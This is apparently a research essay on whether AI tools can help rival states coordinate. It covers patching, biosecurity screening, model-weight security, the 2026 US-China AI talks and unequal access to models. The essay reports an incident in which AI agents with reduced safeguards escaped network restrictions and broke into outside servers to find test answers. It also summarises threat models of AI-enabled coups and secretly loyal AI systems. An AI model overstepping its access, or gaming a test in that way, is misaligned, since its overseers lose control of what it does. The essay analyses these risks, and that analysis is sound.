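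AI can take over more of this work if it sends a fix along with the report. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, recently received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But somebody still has to check the fixes, and one study found that half of AI fixes don't work (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). Companies repairing their own code move faster, since they don't depend on volunteers. Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

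Installing patches takes longest of all. In a study of over 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so AI did not cause the decline. The surge has since given the same organisations far more patches to install.

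If a patch takes two weeks to write, the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, and 43 days to install, users wait about 57 days. If AI wrote the patch in an hour, they would still wait about 43 days. Organisations have a reason to install patches slowly, because a bad one can shut them down. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) mentions outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others, that suggest hurried patching was breaking things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related disadvantage for defenders, who struggle to adopt AI tools in critical sectors without standard ways of checking that the tools are reliable, while attackers can use a tool that often fails.

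The wait before users install a patch matters because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were public but not yet widely patched into working exploits. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that this works less well now that AI agents can build an exploit from small public clues. If attackers need one day after a patch appears to build an exploit and users need 43 to install the patch, the users are exposed for 42 days.

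So far, attackers have used only a small fraction of the flaws that AI has uncovered. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*; Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the patches. Hinton also reports that published flaws of all kinds rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

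In *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) reports less comforting figures from Google, which found almost 100% growth in exploitation. Both sources show more attacks, but they differ on whether attacks are growing as fast as the number of known flaws.

Defenders could gain the advantage in the long run because old code contains a limited number of flaws. Cisco's security researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the flood of patches had peaked. Developers can also scan new code before anyone uses it, when flaws are easy to fix and fixing them reveals nothing to attackers. The weak point is equipment that owners rarely update. Automatic updates would help most here, and some suppliers are already speeding up. Slashdot's *AI Finds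 So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle. Measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login also limit the damage from unpatched flaws.

Restricting access to the strongest models gives people more time to build these defences, though perhaps not much. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand believe that nobody can now keep AI's offensive capabilities out of malicious hands.

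### Defences against engineered diseases

Someone who wants to build a virus will usually need DNA, and the easiest way to get it is to order it from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI can help them recognise sequences that look unfamiliar but would do the same harm.

AI can also help a customer disguise an order for dangerous DNA. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, then ran the resulting DNA sequences through companies' screening software. Many got past it, but after developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned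 proteins would have been harmful. It still shows the advantage of having defenders look for weaknesses first, since they could repair the software before publishing the method.

Screening depends more on agreement than a vaccine does. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders and catch 95% of dangerous ones. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 76% chance of being caught, but a more careful buyer would choose a supplier that doesn't screen. The buyer could also order harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers and join them up. To notice this, the suppliers would have to compare orders that their customers consider confidential. A sealed AI inspector might be well suited to making that comparison.

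Early detection works for outbreaks from any source. Laboratories can sequence genetic material from sewage or travellers, and AI can search the results for a virus that is new or spreading unusually fast. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means about 38 times fewer people are infected when the response begins. Forethought also imagines contact-tracing apps that use AI to give each person advice based on their own risk.

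Cheaper detection could remove a coordination problem. In the earlier example of twenty states, watching for new diseases cost each state 3 and brought it only 1 in return. If AI cut the cost to 0.9, each state would gain more than it spent, so the states would need no agreement to keep watch. They might still need one to share what they found, because a country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourists.

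Medical countermeasures, like software patches, take longer to deploy than to design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine of this type in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. Better AI design could produce vaccines that work against whole families of viruses or are easier to make, but designing a vaccine faster would save at most a few days. Masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work even against a pathogen that nobody has identified, and a country can put them in place before an outbreak.

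### Protecting AI models from theft

Forethought argues that strong computer security would also make it easier to agree not to race, by limiting how far powerful models spread. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, gets the model without having to train it, so a cap on training does little to constrain a party that can steal one.

Theft also makes it riskier for a developer to be cautious. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead and wants to spend six of them on safety research. If its model stays secret, it will still be six months ahead afterwards. If rivals have a 10% chance of stealing the model each month, there is a 47% chance that they will steal it during those six months. Cutting the monthly chance to 1% reduces this to 6%, so the developer can slow down with little risk of losing its lead to theft.

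One protection relies on the file's size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the computers that hold it can send out no more than one gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly three years to copy it. A developer with many customers sends out far more than that in ordinary answers, so it would have to separate those answers from all other outgoing data. AI systems can look for flaws in the developer's own software and read every access log, work that would take too many people to do by hand.

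Leading developers do not yet seem to have security of this standard. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents, running with reduced safeguards, used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions. The agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a test. If these agents could do this, a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model probably could too.

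Laboratory security has two drawbacks for an agreement. It protects the leader's lead, and the prospect of a large and lasting lead is one of the things that might lead a rival to attack. It also keeps out spies, and national intelligence is one of the few existing ways to detect a secret AI project. If two governments both secured their laboratories, they would know less about each other unless they let inspectors in. A leader that wants security without alarming its rival therefore has a reason to offer inspections at the same time. None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

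### Defences that make a rival feel less safe

A state that can defend itself perfectly can also attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival may see its defences as preparation for war, even if the state built them only for protection.

Suppose B has 100 nuclear missiles and relies on them to deter A. A surprise attack by A would destroy 90, and A's missile defence would stop each of the remaining ten with 90% probability. B would still have a 65% chance of hitting A with at least one, which is probably enough to deter an attack. Now suppose AI improves A's defence so that it stops 99%. B's chance of hitting back falls to about 10%. If B fired all 100 missiles first, though, at least one would get through 63% of the time. The better defence has weakened B's deterrent and given B a reason to fire early in a crisis. B could also build more missiles, in which case A may end up no safer. (All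 of these figures assume that the missiles succeed or fail independently.)

Because of this danger, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. Some defences therefore increase the need for agreement. AI that tracked submarines or mobile missile launchers would have a similar effect, since states hide these weapons so that some would survive a first strike.

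Vaccines and air filters are much less threatening, because no major power's deterrent depends on spreading disease. Patches to open-source software protect a rival's computers along with everyone else's, but they also close off ways of spying and sabotage that governments rely on. A state that deters a stronger rival mainly by threatening cyberattacks could see a sudden improvement in that rival's security much as B sees the missile shield. Sharing the defence removes most of the alarm when both sides would rather be safe than able to threaten each other. Missile defence is harder to share, because a rival that understands how the shield works also knows how to get past it.

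## Whether the tools will be ready and adopted in time

All of these tools could work and still arrive too late. AI may not become a good inspector or negotiator until it is also capable enough to be dangerous. Governments also adopt new tools slowly, and an AI inspector that two governments took five years to accept would not help if one of them gained a decisive lead in the fourth year. Finally, rivals may most need to coordinate before anyone knows how to align advanced AI, and tools that depend on aligned AI would not be ready by then.

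### A race between two dates

Suppose a danger will arrive in month 24. A tool that would contain it becomes technically possible in month 20, but testing and adoption take another 12 months, so the tool comes into use in month 32, eight months late. If preparation cuts those 12 months to 3, the tool comes into use in month 23, one month before the danger arrives.

| What changes | Tool possible | Tool in use | Danger arrives | Result |
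|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 20 | Month 32 | Month 24 | 8 months late |
| Research makes the tool possible sooner | Month 16 | Month 28 | Month 24 | 4 months late |
| Preparation cuts testing and adoption to 3 months | Month 20 | Month 23 | Month 24 | 1 month early |
| Same preparation, but AI advances twice as fast | Month 10 | Month 13 | Month 12 | 1 month late |

A tool is on time only if testing and adoption take less time than the gap between the tool becoming possible and the danger arriving. Faster AI progress shortens that gap, from four months to two in the last row, but does little to speed up a ministry's adoption of the tool. If a single new skill creates both the tool and the danger, there is no gap, and any time spent on testing or adoption makes the tool late.

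The exact month matters less when nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 18 and 30. A tool adopted in month 32 would certainly be late, while one adopted in month 23 would have a 58% chance of being on time. Each month earlier would add about eight percentage points.

### How closely helpful and dangerous skills are linked

Defensive and offensive uses are most closely linked in computer security, where repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it. A restricted release can still give defenders access first. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and on 9 June released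 Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests. The defenders therefore had a head start of at least nine weeks, about three weeks more than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to install a patch.

Other tools depend less on dangerous skills. AI systems already negotiate about as well as business students, and reading a data centre's logs doesn't require the ability to design a weapon. But these systems aren't yet reliable against a state that is trying to fool them. That reliability may well come late, since a model that no intelligence service could trick would probably be very capable in other ways too. The worry about dangerous skills therefore applies much more to an AI inspector that must judge on its own whether a hostile government is complying than to AI that drafts, searches or forecasts.

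### The case for speeding up the tools

Differential technological development means advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that create it. Buterin's defensive acceleration is one version. Forethought proposes speeding up particular uses of AI, and argues that even a small speedup could make a remedy arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after.

It suggests several ways to do this. Better training data and benchmarks can make a tool possible sooner, because developers can train a system to improve at anything they can score. Better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task, can also help. Another way is to direct more computing power to the tool's development. As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates computing power also decides which tools come first.

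Testing and adoption need different work, such as building a usable interface, finding customers and preparing institutions. Forethought also recommends building early versions of a tool, partly to attract investment. A foreign ministry that had already settled the legal and security questions with a weak model might only need to test the stronger one, which could plausibly cut the time needed from 12 months to 3. Preparation would save less time with an AI treaty inspector, because both governments would have to vet each new model.

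Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that outside effort now would make these tools arrive much sooner. Companies may build the most valuable tools anyway, so outside effort would only replace theirs. Automation may later make today's work trivially easy to repeat. New methods may also make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought thinks the time saved may be only weeks or months for the most commercially attractive tools, but could be many months or even years for tools that the market neglects.

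This suggests focusing on verification. Businesses will pay for software that negotiates with suppliers, but a tool that checks treaty compliance has only a few possible customers, and none of them has ordered one. Forethought also favours work that will be slow to automate because it needs people, which surely includes getting American and Chinese engineers to test such a tool together.

Work on helpful tools could also speed up AI in general. If a project brings a tool forward by three months but the danger forward by four, it does harm. Forethought considers this unlikely for negotiation tools, which are not central to AI progress, but more plausible for automated research, where methods developed in one field may spread to others.

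Forethought would rather speed up helpful tools than slow down dangerous ones, partly because more people will support that approach. Project Glasswing complicates this preference, because the developer's attempt to put defenses in place before the danger arrived depended on holding a model back as well as on helping defenders use it.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Talks between the United States and China are the most direct evidence of how fast rival governments move. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for efforts to restart them. About five weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

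In September Bessent proposed that the U.S. and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". After Xi visited Washington that week, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

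The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open or out |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a dialogue on AI | Its agenda and who would attend |
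| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident, and any limit on AI |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military actions | How either side would carry out or check the pledge |

The United States and China took more than five months after the Mythos announcement to agree on a communication channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would trigger the channel or what each side would report. The governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out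 that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work.

An agreed channel may also go unused. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that in 2023 the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line about a suspected spy balloon, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A 2015 promise not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain also failed quickly, in part because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

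Before the September summit, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for US-China talks on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials, who had the most experience negotiating with China, were less optimistic than the other group about nearly every topic. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The sample was small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

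MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from each side to use the dialogue to describe how they test models and reduce risks. They think it should not be a negotiation, and neither side should make its own precautions depend on the other's. They think a 2024 meeting in Geneva failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants more from the talks, including some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

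The governments have so far chosen something close to the modest version. Shortly before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange needs no AI inspector because neither side has promised anything that would need inspecting. It could still shorten a later testing period if the two sides' experts learn to trust the same tests.

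### How institutions are adopting AI

Domestic oversight of AI companies may give governments some early practice. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a new US executive order that sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on managing the risks of their models. Outside audits would help more, because auditors who examined AI companies' confidential records would have a use for an AI inspector and could test one years before a treaty needed it.

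Diplomats still seem to be working out what they need. The Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project on AI tools for negotiators was still looking for research questions when it launched. Kimmel reports that Washington and Beijing are both just starting to develop positions on AI safety and recruit experts to work with their leading laboratories. A government that lacks people to discuss AI safety will also struggle to judge whether an AI mediator is fit for use.

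Institutions also need to know that a tool will still be available next month. MacCarthy and Schonander report that three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to it and to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public in response. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but a ministry halfway through a year of testing would have had to stop and wait.

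### Whether better tools would change leaders' minds

On the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying that the two countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

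A simple model shows when better tools would make a difference. Let *s* be what a leader expects to gain from an agreement that both sides keep, including the reduced danger but also the lost growth. Let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats, *d* the chance of detecting this in time, and *L* the loss if it goes undetected. Signing is then worth

*s* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L*

Suppose the chance of cheating, *q*, is 40% and the loss from undetected cheating, *L*, is 50. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is 16. An AI inspector that raised detection to 90% would cut it to 2. For a leader who puts the agreement's value before that loss, *s*, at 10, the inspector would raise its net value from −6 to 8, and the leader would sign. For a leader who thinks the danger is small and puts *s* at −5, the net value would rise from −21 to −7, and the leader would still refuse. Even perfect inspection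 would leave the agreement worth −5 to that leader.

Trump has given reasons of both kinds. Sedensky reports that he argued slowing down would help China catch up. A verified limit on both countries would partly answer that, although a rival can also catch up without cheating, for example by buying chips during a pause in training. In Shenzhen, however, Trump called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. A leader who believes this probably puts *s* low, and an inspector would not raise it, but a trusted forecast of the danger might if he accepted it.

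Reports differ on what Trump ruled out in that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed robust regulation, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still accept a limit agreed with one rival. The second version fits what his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But in both versions Trump also opposed attempts to control or stifle the technology, so it would be optimistic to read the speech as a sign that he would accept such a limit.

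China's reluctance also has mixed causes. Kimmel says China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires, a problem an AI inspector might solve. But Kimmel also thinks Beijing may see proposed deals as a covert way to contain it, and notes that in nuclear weapons China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. Inspection technology would not make accepting second place attractive. Both governments may also want talks that achieve nothing, since talking makes them look responsible and requires little of them.

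The talks have also left out some of the most valuable things to trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September preparations excluded American export controls on chips, and the United States tightened those controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips and safety separate, so that a quarrel over chips cannot block work on safety. That is sensible for an exchange of testing methods, but it would seriously handicap negotiations over a limit on training, because an AI mediator can't find a trade between issues that the governments refuse to discuss together.

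Political will can change faster than institutions can build tools. Before the Beijing summit, the two governments had gone two years without an official dialogue on AI safety, and the Mythos announcement helped end that gap within weeks. A worse shock might make leaders want real limits just as suddenly. They would then have to use whatever tools were ready, which is a good reason to build and test inspectors before leaders ask for them.

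### What partly aligned AI can do

If nobody knows how to align the next generation of models, rivals may need to agree to give researchers more time. At that stage their best tools will be AI systems that are only partly aligned, or whose alignment nobody can confirm.

People may still have grounds to trust a weak model, because it can't do much harm even if its training went wrong. But this main reason for trust weakens as models improve, and it no longer applies to models capable enough for the hardest inspections. Until researchers can confirm alignment directly, it makes sense to use the least capable model that can do each job.

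A partly aligned system may also do a job badly without anyone noticing. If carelessness cut an AI inspector's detection rate from 90% to 60%, inspections could still deter cheating, provided the inspector was equally likely to miss any breach. But if it missed only one kind of breach, a party that knew which kind could cheat that way without being caught.

A reasonable reply is to begin with tasks where people can check the result and a mistake does little harm. Inspectors can visit buildings that an AI system flags because they may hide a data centre, negotiators can reject a clause it drafts, and a simple program can check a formal proof whatever system wrote it. Declaring a country free of secret training runs is a much worse first task, because no one can check that answer directly.

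Open-source software may be the best place for rivals to begin cooperating. Kimmel's former officials thought cooperation on it feasible, and maintainers can examine a patch without trusting the model that wrote it. The United States and China could each use their own models to search the same public code for flaws, then compare results. If one model had held back, the other's results might reveal it.

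Success at such work would shorten the adoption period, because officials would learn how the systems fail and settle who may use them. It would provide less evidence about alignment, because a system that behaves well when mistakes do little harm and people check its work may behave differently when it alone decides whether a superpower has cheated.

The earliest agreements may therefore have to rely on older methods. Counting chips and installing cameras could take less than a year and would not need aligned AI. In the opening example, if a pause started after month 20 and delayed the danger by nine months, to month 33, even the unprepared tool would arrive in time, in month 32. But the two governments would first have to agree on the pause, using mostly human inspectors and negotiators.

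## Unequal access to the tools

Even if the tools arrive in time, they may reach some parties long before others. A party without them can end up worse off than if nobody had them, because outsiders sometimes benefit when others fail to coordinate. Suppose three rich states buy a mineral from a poorer one, and competition between them keeps the price at 10 per unit. If an AI mediator helps the buyers agree to pay no more than 6, they save 4 on every unit and the poorer state loses 4.

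| Who has the tools | Who could lose | How |
|---|---|---|
| A state or alliance | Other states | Members settle on a common position, and outsiders have to bargain with all of them at once |
| Companies | Customers and workers | Stronger agents get better terms, and rival companies stop competing |
| A small group inside a state | The rest of society | The group can seize power with fewer people to recruit and keep quiet |

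### When a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from Project Deal, the market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times without telling the 69 employees that their agents might differ. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

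For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller 12–13% of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

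Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Employees rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. But the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 employees who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus. In a group that small, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest preference. These employees could also compare the results of all four runs, whereas a customer in a real market would see only one.

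Better instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no significant advantage on price after Anthropic controlled for their asking prices. Instructions did matter in the large negotiation contest described earlier, where every agent ran on the same model, so skill in directing an agent may be another source of inequality.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine models on sales of electronics, vehicles and property, using imaginary money. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 acted for both buyer and seller. The table shows how prices changed when a weaker model replaced it on one side.

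| Weaker model | When it was the buyer | When it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Paid 2.1% more | Received 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paid 2.1% more | Received 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Paid 1.1% more | Received 6.9% less |

The three weak sellers' prices dropped by 9.5% on average. If a seller's goods cost it 80% of the usual price, a drop of that size would wipe out almost half its profit. Weaker agents also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to spend more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when asked and then paid more than the list price. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who rely on small models on their phones while merchants use large ones in the cloud.

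Better agents can also make a deal more valuable to both sides. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the most capable group of models captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the least capable group 91.0%. But if only one side upgrades, the other may lose. Suppose two weak agents create a total gain of 91 and split it evenly, for 45.5 each. One party then gets a stronger agent, which raises the total to 96 and takes 55% of it. That party gets 52.8 and the other gets 43.2. A shopper with the weaker agent can try another shop, but a small country negotiating with a superpower often has no alternative partner.

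### Who can use the strongest models

In 2026, access to the most capable models depended heavily on decisions by one company and one government. Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview in stages after its limited release in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) described one of the first extensions. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, its unrestricted counterpart, only to a small group of vetted partners.

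Three days later, the US government barred foreign access, even for Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

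The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on security. It kept the right to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). While the controls were in force, some early partners kept Mythos Preview, an exception covered by Techzine, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that it could no longer have the access Anthropic had offered. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

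Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes Washington deciding which of its NATO allies could use the models with the strongest hacking skills. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they exaggerated the danger, because the June order was a hasty reaction to a suspected security problem and the United States has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. That is a fair reading of the motive, but whatever the motive, a foreign ministry would be in the same trouble if its AI delegate stopped working halfway through a negotiation.

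Public access has since improved. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public version still has safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for the full one. On a test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the full version 75.3%. A member of the public can probably get much the same help as a vetted organisation with drafting a treaty or forecasting an election.

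Open-weight models offer access that no company or government can switch off. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

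Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests with private questions but by only four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Comparisons with released models also leave out any unreleased models the leading companies are using internally.

### When a few months matter

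A short lag in access to the best models matters little when a task only has to be done to a fixed standard. For example, once an open-weight model can reliably compare a data centre's logs with its electricity bills, a government loses little by not having a better model for this task.

The result of a direct contest depends on which side is better. If skill at some task doubles every four months, a party three months behind has about 59% of the leader's skill, and a party six months behind has about 35%. Those ratios stay the same however skilled both become.

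A delay in access to a new model matters most when the leader can use that time to gain something it can keep after others catch up. Suppose a group needs two months with the model to carry out a plan, and others could stop the plan if they had the same model. If the others get the model after three months, they are a month too late, but if the plan takes a year, they have nine months to stop it.

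An attacker does not always need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. GLM 5.3 was well behind the frontier, but it was fast enough because it only had to produce the exploits before the update reached users, which did not require outperforming a better model.

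Giving everyone the same model would also leave computing power very unequal. A company with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 times as many copies as a charity with ten. It could rehearse a negotiation thousands of times while the charity prepared once. Forethought expects tools for negotiation, group decisions and settling disputes to favour wealthy users by default, partly because the tools may need so much computing.

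### Companies that cooperate against their customers

Competition protects customers partly by making it hard for rival sellers to trust each other. Suppose two firms can each make a product for $10. While they compete, the price stays at $10 and customers buy 100 units. If the firms agree to charge $15, customers buy only 50. The firms gain $250 between them, but customers lose $375, with $250 in higher prices and $125 in lost benefit from the purchases they no longer make.

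What threatens this cartel is that either firm can secretly undercut the other. By keeping the agreement, each earns $125. By charging slightly less than $15, a firm can take all the customers and earn almost $250, unless the other firm finds out in time and cuts its own price, in which case the cheat earns nothing. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating earns about 250 × (1 − *d*), so each firm keeps the agreement when

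250 × (1 − *d*) ≤ 125, or *d* ≥ 1/2

The cartel could use each tool for the same purpose the tool was meant to serve in a treaty. A sealed AI inspector could read both firms' invoices, tell each firm only whether the other had kept to the agreed price, and delete everything else. That might raise *d* well above 1/2 and leave investigators with very little evidence. An AI mediator could divide the market between the firms, and AI delegates could refuse to undercut the agreed price.

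Forethought lists price-setting and crime rings among the uses of confidential coordination, and also warns that AI companies could collude against everyone else. This concern complicates efforts to get those companies to slow down together. Two developers who agree to delay a powerful model are restricting supply, as cartels do. Unlike a cartel's restrictions, the delay may make outsiders safer, but they can judge whether it does only if they know the terms of the agreement.

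### Small groups that could seize power

A coup usually needs many people, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. If each person independently has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a plot involving 50 people has an 8% chance of staying secret, while one involving five has a 77% chance.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could do the work of the missing 45. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI project could build military systems that pass every security test but are secretly loyal to that person. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use the models' skill at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could take over.

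Obedient AI soldiers would be dangerous even if everyone had equally good models, because the danger depends on who commands them. Exclusive use of the strongest models is more directly a problem of access. Developers already routinely have their own models before anyone else does. Sobhan reports that a 2026 executive order also sets up a voluntary scheme that lets the US government have advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The scheme is obviously useful for safety testing, but it would be safer if representatives of Congress or the courts were present.

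Confidential coordination could help coup plotters recruit the people they still need. An officer who would join a coup if twenty others did can't safely ask whether they would. A secure system could collect each officer's conditions and reveal the names only when enough people were willing.

The same system could help officers who would refuse an illegal order if enough colleagues refused too, or citizens who would join a protest of 100,000 but not one of 100. But a government planning to stay in power illegally could ban the system for citizens and keep it for itself. Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests already coordinate more easily than large groups, and that tyrants have long tried to stop people from forming networks.

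Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would examine constitutions, treaties and company rules for exploitable weaknesses. If legislators and journalists all had it, they could find and close loopholes, but a faction with sole access could find loopholes to use for itself.

### Wide release and dangerous skills

Giving everyone the tools would make access more equal, but the most capable general models can also help people break into computers or make biological weapons. It is difficult to spread the useful skills without the dangerous ones.

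| Form of access | Who can withdraw it | Who can use the dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full model for vetted organisations | The developer or its government | Vetted organisations |
| Public model with safeguards | The developer or its government | Mostly nobody else, unless they defeat the safeguards |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | Anyone |

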